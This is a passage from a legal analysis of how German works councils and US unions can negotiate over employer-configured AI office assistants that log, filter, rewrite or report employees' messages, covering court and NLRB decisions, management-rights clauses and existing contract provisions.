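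The ruling fits the purpose of no. 6, since the company learned nothing about its staff, but it is narrow. If an employer buys licences and staff log in with company accounts, the software stores their prompts where the employer can read them, and the court's reasoning supports the council's case. The decision also does not bind other courts, because a first-instance court made it in urgent proceedings.

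An assistant built into an office suite also raises the question of which works council may negotiate. In *Technische Überwachungseinrichtung* (2022), Germany's Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) ruled against a local council in a case about Microsoft Office 365. Advant Beiten's *Competence of the General Works Council* (2022) explains that the employer planned to run the software as a single, centrally administered system for all its sites. The court held that because such a system could monitor everyone centrally, only a company-wide rule was technically possible, so the central works council, which represents all the sites, had to negotiate it.

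An assistant that belongs to the same suite should follow the same rule. If the Cologne company has other sites, the night shift's own council could not settle the alert with management. The central council must settle the whole matter and take account of special features of individual sites, which could include a shift whose members rarely meet their colleagues in person.

### The four settings in Cologne

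The Cologne council's position is strongest on setting C. The alert checks what people write and reports them by name, so the employer needs the council's consent under no. 6 to introduce it, and again to add categories that the agreement does not cover. The council keeps its right to decide how the company prevents harassment, even if the company argues that the law obliges it to do so. Section 87 does not apply where legislation already prescribes the matter, but German law does not prescribe software that scans messages.

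No agreement should be able to authorise a category for "union interest". Section 75 requires both the employer and the council to ensure that nobody is discriminated against for trade union activities or convictions, and a conciliation committee could hardly ignore that. Before dismissing the worker because of an alert, HR would have to give the council its reasons.

The block in setting A usually comes under no. 6 as well, because most filters record what they stopped and whose message it was. If a filter stores nothing, the council could rely on no. 1, because a filter that blocks discussion of pay in the staff chat enforces a rule about how colleagues talk to each other. The employer would have a better argument against applying no. 1 to a filter that only stops payroll files from leaving the company, since handling files properly is part of the work.

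In Setting B, German law can do more than the rules covered so far. The council can already negotiate over the assistant because the assistant keeps a log, but no. 6 is meant to protect staff from monitoring, so the employer could object that it gives the council no say over tone. No. 1 seems the better basis if the assistant changes messages between colleagues automatically, because the employer is then deciding how they may address each other. If the assistant only suggests a draft, the employer could cite the Hamburg court's emphasis on voluntary use, and the council might have only its right to consultation under section 90.

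The rewrite may also obstruct a right under section 86a of the Act, which lets any employee propose a subject to the council. If 5% of the staff support the proposal, the council must put it on the agenda within two months. The worker would need to find supporters to get the night rate onto the agenda this way, and an assistant that deletes "Who will raise it with HR together?" removes the kind of sentence she would need to find them.

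The council has least influence over setting D, because an employer's opinion of unions is neither a monitoring device nor a rule of conduct. The council could insist that HR not learn who asked about unions, and could ask to see the employer's text. It could also propose adding contact details for the council and the unions to the assistant's answer, but the employer would be free to refuse.

### What goes into an agreement

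Companies seldom publish their works agreements on AI assistants, but agreements on the office software around them are easier to find. Thieltges's *Einführung und Anwendung von Office 365*, written for the union-linked Hans Böckler Foundation, presents and annotates a real agreement as an example of good practice. German agreements of this kind commonly forbid the employer to use data from the software to assess performance or behaviour, specify who may open the logs, and set deletion periods.

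The ban on performance analysis usually has exceptions, such as a suspected crime or a serious breach of duty, and their wording largely determines how much the ban protects workers. "Serious breach of duty" could include an angry sentence about the HR director. A council that wants to protect complaints could limit the exception to specific facts that somebody has reported, so that the software's analysis cannot be the basis for suspicion. It also needs a minimum size for any group the software reports on. Even in a factory of 2,000, a report on the night shift's mood could let HR guess who is unhappy if only six people work nights.

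Restricting who may open the log protects workers better than restricting what the employer may do with it afterwards. In its 2023 decision on camera footage, the Federal Labour Court also held that an employer and a works council cannot stop a court from considering evidence. A judge could therefore admit prompts in a dismissal case even if the agreement barred HR from using them. A court cannot consider a prompt that the company deleted after two weeks, so the retention period may be the most important number in the agreement.

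An AI assistant changes more often than older software, so the works council agreement should list the assistant's instructions, blocked terms and alert categories in an annex and specify which changes require new talks.

A signed works agreement binds the employer more firmly than an ordinary policy. Under section 77, it applies directly to every employee, and she cannot waive her rights under it without the council's consent. An employer could not get round a limit on log access by having new recruits sign a form. Either side can normally terminate the agreement with three months' notice, but on matters such as monitoring its terms continue to apply until a new agreement replaces them. (It still cannot lower the GDPR's protection, as the Court of Justice held in the Workday case.)

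### The council's own messages

A works council negotiating over the assistant may also be using it. If a member asks it to summarise the council's bargaining position, the prompt goes into a log that the employer controls. Section 78 forbids anyone to obstruct council members in their duties, and an employer that read their preparations would clearly be doing so.

Section 79a makes the employer legally responsible for personal data that the council processes in its work, which makes data protection harder to organise. The Act requires the company's data protection officer to keep confidential anything that would reveal how the council forms its opinions, but that duty does not stop an administrator from opening a log. The council should therefore have the employer exclude its members' accounts from prompt logs, alerts and searches, and should keep its files in storage that only the council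 can open. Many assistants answer from any document the user has permission to read, so if somebody saved the council's notes in the wrong shared folder, a manager could receive a summary without looking for them.

The Act lets works councils meet by video under certain conditions but forbids recording, so any automatic note-taker has to be off during those meetings.

Excluding the council's accounts protects only the council's side of a conversation. When the night-shift worker writes to the council, her draft goes into her own log, and the alert can scan the message as she sends it. The employer could exempt messages to the council's address, but that would not cover a draft with no recipient yet. Calling a number posted on the notice board is probably the safest way to reach the council about a complaint.

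### Delay and the reply to it

Employers complain that co-determination takes too long. The law firm Luther says some councils obstruct new software on principle, in its view exercising their right "solely for the sake of co-determination", and calls the case law too rigid. dpa-AFX's *Arbeitgeber* (2026) reported in September that employers wanted to restrict councils' involvement in certain cases and speed it up, so that companies could act more freely in crises and restructurings.

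The complaint has some merit for minor tools. In 2018 the Federal Labour Court refused to exempt trivial cases from no. 6, so an attendance spreadsheet can require an agreement. But the complaint is much weaker for an assistant that stores drafts and can report on them, because the right exists to control that kind of monitoring.

The metalworkers' union rejected the proposals the next day, as dpa-AFX's *IG Metall* (2026) reported. Its regional organisation, IG Metall Baden-Württemberg, argues that employers should rule out performance and behaviour monitoring from the start, because it is what staff fear most about digital assistants. This could also save time, since giving up the alert and the long log at the outset would remove much of what the council would bargain over. The Act also allows an employer to set up a standing conciliation committee in advance, which can shorten later disputes.

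Councils have their own reason to want fewer separate negotiations, since each must work out the same technical questions about the same few products. Ernesto Klengel, who directs a labour law institute at the Hans Böckler Foundation, accepts that councils do their best to limit the risks. But in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen*, Klengel (2026) considers standards above the company level essential in the medium term.

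According to Covington's guide, Germany's governing parties want to make it easier and faster for employers to introduce AI while respecting co-determination. They expected employers' associations and unions to develop proposals, possibly including changes to the Works Constitution Act. In December 2026 the employers' confederation BDA and the union confederation DGB agreed on a joint position on AI's economic opportunities, but not on the role of co-determination, according to *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026).

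## When must an employer bargain over the tool, and what have unions won?

American workers have no works councils, and the night-shift worker's company has no union. If its staff chose one, the company would have to bargain over pay, hours and working conditions, which probably include an alert that reports messages to HR. The union would only have to show that the company had changed working conditions without bargaining, not that the alert amounts to spying.

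### The duty to bargain

Section 8(a)(5) of the labour act makes it an unfair labour practice for an employer to refuse to bargain with its employees' union. The duty covers wages, hours and "other terms and conditions of employment", which lawyers call mandatory subjects. An employer may discuss other matters, such as its advertising, but does not have to.

In *NLRB v. Katz* (1962), the Supreme Court held that an employer breaks this duty if it changes a mandatory subject on its own during negotiations, even if it bargains sincerely about everything else. The employer in that case had altered sick leave and raised pay. The Court thought such a change frustrates bargaining much as "a flat refusal" does. The duty continues after the two sides sign a contract. Neither side has to reopen what the contract settles, but the employer must still bargain before changing a working condition that the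 contract leaves open.

The employer must tell the union while the plan can still change, answer relevant questions and negotiate in good faith, but it does not have to agree to anything. If the talks reach a genuine impasse, it may put its last offer into effect. Unlike in Germany, no conciliation committee imposes terms, but an American union can strike over the issue unless it has promised not to.

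### From hidden cameras to prompt logs

The test for a mandatory subject comes from a 1979 Supreme Court case about food prices at a Ford plant. The subject must be "plainly germane to the 'working environment'", and it must not be a managerial decision at "the core of entrepreneurial control".

In *Colgate-Palmolive* (1997), the Board applied this test to hidden cameras, after employees objected to filming in a restroom and a fitness room. It compared the cameras to drug tests, medical examinations and lie detectors, which employers already had to bargain over. Employers use all of these to check for misconduct, and employees can lose their jobs over the results. The Board also found that using cameras does not concern the basic direction of a business.

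The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Law at Work* (1997) explained the *Colgate-Palmolive* ruling in terms of a "gray area of privacy", but the courts have since relied more on job security. Anheuser-Busch hid cameras around a rooftop room at its St. Louis brewery, where it suspected drug use, and argued that *Colgate-Palmolive* did not apply because the room was less private than a restroom. In *Brewers & Maltsters, Local Union No. 6 v. National Labor Relations Board* (2005), the D.C. Circuit answered that the test is the working environment, not privacy.

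The closest case to an AI alert is *Endurance Environmental Solutions, LLC* (2024), in which the NLRB held that a waste-hauling company had to bargain over the plainly visible cameras it bought for its 400 trucks. The cameras recorded continuously but permanently kept only the 15 seconds around an event such as hard braking. An outside firm watched and scored each clip, and Endurance then decided whether to coach or discipline the driver. A classifier that scans every message, keeps those that match and passes them to HR works in nearly the same way.

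The alert in setting C is therefore very likely a mandatory subject of bargaining, although the Board does not appear to have decided a case about an AI assistant. It is less certain that an employer must bargain over a prompt log kept only for security. In a 1994 case, the Board did not require a company to bargain over a camera pointed at a faulty alarm wire, and an employer could argue that its log likewise monitors the system, not the staff. That argument fails if HR is allowed to open the log to investigate an employee.

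A filter that drops messages without recording them is not used to investigate anyone, so the union would have to argue that it is a rule about how staff may talk to each other. If the price of a canteen lunch is germane to the working environment, whether a message reaches a colleague should be too. The employer would reply that *Caesars* lets it ban personal use of its systems altogether. But *Caesars* concerned what an employer may forbid under Section 8(a)(1), while a *Katz* complaint is about a change made without bargaining. If staff have chatted freely for years, a new filter changes an established condition.

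Setting B is the weakest case for the union. Nobody loses a job because of the rewrite, and the employer would describe the tool as a better spell-checker. A union might do better to rely on the rule against direct dealing, which stops an employer from negotiating pay with individual employees instead of the union. The Act lets an employee take up her own grievance with management, so a polite query to HR would not break that rule. But if the assistant kept turning complaints about the night rate into private queries, and HR answered them with individual raises, the employer would be at serious risk of breaking it.

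For setting D, the employer does not have to bargain over its opinion of unions, but it would probably have to bargain over keeping a record of who asked.

Courts may now be less willing to accept the Board's view of when an employer must bargain over a tool. The D.C. Circuit gave the Board "considerable deference" on what counts as a mandatory subject, as did the Seventh Circuit in *National Steel Corporation v. National Labor Relations Board* (2003). Since the Supreme Court curbed deference to agencies in 2024, an employer can ask a court to apply the test itself. Even so, employers' lawyers are cautious. Whitbread, in *Labor Organizing and AI*, advises unionised employers to prepare to bargain if an AI tool could materially affect working conditions.

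### Bargaining over effects

An employer can make some decisions without bargaining, but it must still bargain over their effects on employees. The usual example is closing part of a business. The employer need not negotiate the closure, but it must bargain over matters such as severance pay.

An employer might similarly claim that replacing its whole office suite with one that includes an assistant is a business decision. The union could still bargain over how long the company keeps prompts, who may read them and whether an alert can lead to discipline. For the night-shift worker, those terms matter more than which product the company buys.

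A union also has more influence before the software is running, so timing matters. Endurance announced its cameras to the drivers without first telling their union, the Teamsters. Because of a supply shortage, the five or six trucks that the union's members drove still had no cameras when the case came to a hearing. The Board found a violation anyway, because the company had announced its decision and refused to bargain over it. A union could likewise object as soon as an employer announces an AI assistant.

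### Asking for the settings

A union cannot bargain over a configuration it has not seen, so the Act requires an employer to hand over information relevant to the union's work. The Seventh Circuit defines relevance broadly, much as courts do when the parties exchange evidence before a trial.

National Steel hid a camera in a manager's office at its Illinois plant to find out who was using the office at night, and dismissed an employee who had been making long-distance calls. When the plant's unions asked for all information about hidden cameras, the company refused, saying that revealing the cameras' locations would defeat their purpose. The court accepted that the company had a legitimate interest in secrecy, but required it to negotiate an arrangement that met both sides' needs, such as a confidentiality agreement, rather than refuse outright.

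An employer could make the same objection to disclosing its list of blocked terms, since staff who know the terms can avoid them. Following *National Steel*, it might let two union officers read the list if they keep it confidential. It has less reason to withhold the alert categories, the retention period and the names of people with access. It may have promised to protect a vendor's trade secrets, but it usually writes the standing instructions itself.

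The union's right to information could also make up for limits at the NLRB. Regional offices must now keep their requests to employers narrow, so a worker who files a charge over a blocked message may never learn the rest of the configuration. Her union could ask for the full configuration. IATSE Local 729, an entertainment industry union local, lists a sample AI information request by the lawyer David Rosenfeld, with a note that users should edit it to fit their situation.

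### If the employer does not bargain

The usual remedy is an order to bargain, which may come too late for workers already disciplined over what the software recorded. Anheuser-Busch disciplined 16 employees over its rooftop footage and dismissed five of them for drug use. The Board found that the company should have bargained over the cameras but left the discipline in place, because Section 10(c) of the Act forbids the Board to reinstate anyone dismissed "for cause". The D.C. Circuit sent that question back to the Board over the dissent of Judge Sentelle, who thought the statute's wording settled it. In 2007 the Board again refused to undo the discipline.

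A worker who sent threats could therefore lose her job because of an alert that the employer should have bargained over. But the night-shift worker's message is protected and so is not misconduct. Dismissing her for it would be unlawful whether or not the company had bargained over the alert.

### What a management-rights clause gives away

Most union contracts contain a management-rights clause, which lists matters the employer may decide alone. An employer that installs software without bargaining usually cites this clause, and the Board has changed how it interprets such clauses.

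The present test requires the clause to show a "clear and unmistakable" waiver, meaning that the union knowingly gave up its right to bargain over the particular subject. Under the alternative, contract coverage, the Board uses the ordinary rules for interpreting contracts to decide whether the employer's action falls "within the compass or scope" of the clause, which need not mention the subject.

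Endurance's contract let it "implement changes in equipment". An administrative judge, applying contract coverage, reasoned that trucks are equipment and that adding cameras changes them, so the company did not have to bargain. In December 2024 the Board overruled *MV Transportation*, the 2019 decision that had introduced contract coverage, and found that the clause waived nothing, because it did not mention monitoring or discipline. (Endurance's own emails did not help it. When its safety manager asked whether he needed to notify the union, the general manager replied that they would "have to run this by all of our union divisions".)

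The table applies both tests to that clause and to two others from NLRB Research's *CBA Research Memo* (2026). A language model compiled the memo from a database of union contracts, and the memo includes a warning about possible errors.

| What the employer may do under its contract | "Clear and unmistakable" waiver | Contract coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Endurance: "implement changes in equipment" | No waiver for cameras, so almost certainly none for a prompt log | Covers cameras, and probably a log on company computers |
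| Volkswagen, Chattanooga: make rules after notice, which the union may challenge as unreasonable | Probably no waiver for an alert; in 1989 the Board held that a right to make rules did not cover drug testing | Probably covers a rule that blocks certain messages |
| Costa Security Services: choose how to monitor and investigate employees, including with "electronic monitoring equipment" | Probably a waiver for the log and the alert, but not for the rewrite | Covers the log and the alert; the rewrite is doubtful |

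The Costa clause shows that an employer can obtain the right to act without bargaining under either test if it asks for that right openly. The majority in *Endurance* saw this as an advantage, reasoning that the waiver test lets the two sides bargain over what matters now and leave the rest for later, whereas contract coverage encourages employers to demand the vaguest possible wording and forces unions to try to list every exception.

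Marvin Kaplan, the only dissenter, replied that management-rights clauses are standard practice and serve both sides. He thought the majority's test amounted to an "irrebuttable presumption" against the employer, according to Zakluiewicz, Devlin and Stanevich in *NLRB Returns to "Clear and Unmistakable Waiver" Standard for Unilateral Changes*. He has a point about ordinary machinery, since an employer that wins the right to change its equipment should not have to bargain again over every new forklift. The majority's argument is stronger for AI assistants. Nobody who signed Endurance's contract in 2018 could have had in mind software that reads messages for their meaning, so a court would be inventing an agreement if it found that the union had given up its right to bargain over such software.

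The two tests also differ on bargaining over a decision's effects. The Board holds that a union that gives up bargaining over a decision keeps its right to bargain over the effects unless the employer proves otherwise. Zakluiewicz and colleagues note that the federal appeals courts for the D.C. and Seventh Circuits disagree. Under the courts' approach, a few words about equipment in a contract could end a union's right to bargain over both the alert and the discipline that follows.

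### How long the present test may last

Carey has asked the Board to return to the contract coverage standard as part of her August programme. Two of the three members who voted for the waiver test, McFerran and Wilcox, have since left the Board. The NLRB's *Board Returns to 'Clear and Unmistakable Waiver' Standard* lists the votes. The Board does not appear to have overruled *Endurance* yet.

Employers may not need to wait for it to do so. The D.C., First, Second and Seventh Circuits already use contract coverage, and the Act lets an employer appeal any Board order to the D.C. Circuit. A union could therefore win before the Board under the waiver test and lose on appeal under contract coverage. Endurance has itself gone to the D.C. Circuit. Law360's *Endurance Environmental Solutions, LLC v. NLRB* reports that the Board defended its ruling there in June 2025 despite the court's "well-established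 qualms" about the waiver test. The court does not appear to have ruled, but the Board can expect less deference than it used to get. In July 2026 the D.C. Circuit (2026) had to reconsider another Board rule, on the duties of a company's new owner, because it had upheld that rule by deferring to the Board.

The waiver test may not apply to every contract signed between 2019 and 2024. The majority applied it to Endurance, whose contract dated from before the 2019 change, but did not decide whether to apply it in every pending case. McFerran wanted to leave open an exception for employers that could prove they had relied on the 2019 test when they negotiated.

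Carey also wants to revisit two 2023 decisions, *Wendt* and *Tecnocap*. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, they substantially narrowed an employer's defence that a change continued its past practice. That defence may matter as much as waiver for AI assistants, because vendors update them so often. An employer that has installed every update for three years could argue that a new alert category continues that practice. The union would answer that routine updates do not normally add a feature that reports workers to HR.

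### What members say their contracts contain

No official count of AI clauses exists, but a survey gives some idea of how common rules on monitoring are. For Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026), the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez had YouGov survey 1,634 union members in early 2025.

About 38% of respondents said their contract contained at least one provision on electronic monitoring or automated management. The most common provision, reported by 23%, required the employer to notify workers before introducing such tools. Only 18% said their employer had to explain how it would use the data, and 12% said they could correct the data. Most people who reported any provision named only one or two.

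These are members' beliefs about their contracts, and 42% did not know what theirs contained. The appendix's breakdown by union is even rougher. The share ranged from 17.4% in AFSCME, which mainly represents public employees, to 54.5% in the Service Employees International Union. Equitable Growth had only 56 respondents from the Communications Workers of America (CWA).

Among members with contracts from 2021 or earlier, 51% reported at least one protection, compared with 36% of those with contracts from 2024 or 2025. Unions were bargaining over cameras and vehicle tracking long before AI office assistants existed, so many of these clauses probably concern trucks and warehouses. The survey had no questions about drafting tools or message filters.

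Members were also about seven percentage points more likely to report such provisions if their union had prepared to strike, and the difference was similar if it had invited members to bargaining sessions. This does not prove that either tactic won the clauses, since stronger unions may do both and also win better contracts.

*Negotiating Tech* (Kresge, 2025), a searchable inventory from the University of California, Berkeley, is probably the largest collection of union contract clauses on technology. It includes provisions from more than 175 agreements, which Kresge found by reviewing over 500. She did not aim for a representative sample, so the share of agreements with such provisions cannot be read as a national rate.

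### What the clauses do

The CWA's contract with the consultancy Accenture forbids "keystroke or mouse monitoring programs to track or assess an Employee". The ban has no exceptions, but it might not cover prompt logs, since a company could say that it stores finished text and does not record keystrokes. The contract also creates a committee of two employees chosen by the union and two managers, which meets every quarter to discuss workplace tools. A committee like that could raise a bad filter setting within weeks, without anyone filing a charge.

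A plumbers' union negotiated a broader rule on phones with the National Fire Sprinkler Association. Their agreement bars any company app "capable of" tracking location from members' personal phones, so the union doesn't have to prove how the employer uses the app. Similarly, a German works council only has to show that software is able to monitor staff.

The clause that comes closest to protecting union communications is in an agreement between the air traffic controllers' union and the Federal Aviation Administration. The agency may use information about union representatives' use of its equipment "solely for monitoring compliance with information security" rules, and only the people responsible for those rules may see it. A similar sentence about an AI assistant would keep a shop steward's drafts away from HR. But it protects only the union's representatives, and the night-shift worker,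 who is writing to her colleagues, would get nothing from it. (As a federal agency, the FAA bargains under a separate statute.)

Other unions have negotiated over AI in general. In December 2023 the CWA announced an agreement with ZeniMax, a video game company that Microsoft owns. The agreement requires ZeniMax to notify the union when its use of AI may affect members' work, and to bargain on request.

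AFSCME's *Lunch and Learn* (July 2026) gives negotiators sample wording that is much better suited to assistants. It defines electronic monitoring to include the "analysis of employee activity, communications" and other data by software or AI. An employer could not introduce, expand or modify such monitoring without notice and bargaining. It would also have to verify any automated inference independently and could not make one the "sole basis for discipline". The word "modified" matters most for assistants, because the employer would have to bargain again when an administrator adds an alert category. These are proposals, however, and the existing clause that AFSCME reproduces as a starting point lets management use camera footage to discipline staff.

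More clauses are probably on the way. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Pushes AI Protections in Work Contracts* (2026) reported in April that unions were prioritizing limits on mass layoffs caused by AI and on overly broad surveillance.

### Politico and the 60 days

The PEN Guild, the NewsGuild-CWA unit that represents journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News, has already successfully enforced an AI clause. Its first contract, ratified in 2024, requires 60 days' notice and good-faith bargaining before the company introduces AI tools that "substantively materially impact job duties or could lead to layoffs". AI used in newsgathering must also meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

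During the Democratic convention that August, Politico published AI-written live summaries. It also gave paying subscribers a tool that generated policy reports from its journalists' work. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), an arbitrator found that Politico had broken its union contract in both cases. Nobody had edited the output, which contained serious errors, and the company had neither notified the union nor bargained. Politico's chief executive and its global editor-in-chief said they respected the decision, according to the trade publication Press Gazette.

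The arbitrator ruled on 26 November 2025, and the two sides then negotiated a remedy. In May 2026 the company agreed to shut down the report tool and not to bring back the summaries (NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* (2026)).

Arbitration has practical advantages over a charge at the NLRB. The union decides whether to bring the case, whereas the NLRB's General Counsel can decline to pursue a charge, and a change of Board majority does not change the contract. Arbitration can also be faster. The Politico journalists filed their grievances in August 2024 and had a ruling 15 months later. The Teamsters filed their charge against Endurance in March 2021 and waited nearly four years for the Board's decision, and the NLRB's *Endurance Environmental Solutions, LLC* docket still listed the case as open in 2026. However, an award binds only the parties to the contract, so other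 employers can ignore it.

The Politico clause would do little to protect staff messages, because it applies to tools that affect job duties or threaten jobs, and an alert on the office chat does neither. Under the Board's waiver test, the union could still rely on the Act for anything the clause leaves out. Under the contract coverage test, however, a company might argue that an article requiring bargaining over some AI tools, together with a broad management-rights clause, lets it introduce the others without bargaining. A clause about AI and jobs may therefore not protect members' conversations.

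### Agreements in Europe

European unions negotiate such terms for whole industries and single companies, in addition to the works agreements that councils sign. Spain's 2021 agreement for the banking industry gives employees a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated variables, except where the law allows it, and lets them ask for a person to intervene. Banks must also tell staff representatives about AI that makes personnel decisions without human involvement. Neither rule would cover the alert in setting C, because someone in HR reads it before acting.

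The main EU-level union and employer organisations signed a framework agreement on digitalisation in 2020. It suggests giving workers' representatives digital facilities such as an electronic notice board. This comes closer than the Spanish agreement to protecting a means of communication, but it depends on national unions and employers to put it into practice.

Public Services International, a global federation of public-sector unions, has a *Digital Bargaining Hub* that collects clauses from many countries on digital tools, algorithms and workers' data.

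### The clause nobody seems to have

None of the clauses that NLRB Research quotes covers software that drafts, rewrites or blocks what employees write to each other. The AI article in Politico's union contract doesn't cover it either, nor do the Spanish and EU-level agreements. AFSCME's sample wording would cover an alert, because an alert analyses communications, but it would not clearly cover a filter that keeps no record or an assistant that softens a complaint. The large collections may contain a clause that covers these tools, but it would be rare.

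Unions have had little reason so far to ask for a clause on how employers configure AI assistants, because employers and unions have mostly argued over AI that replaces people or measures their work. A union could write such a clause from parts that others have already won or drafted, taking prior bargaining over changes from AFSCME, the restriction on who may see the data from the air traffic controllers, and the flat prohibition from Accenture. It would have to add a new sentence barring the employer from configuring an assistant to block, reword or report what employees write to each other about their pay and conditions.
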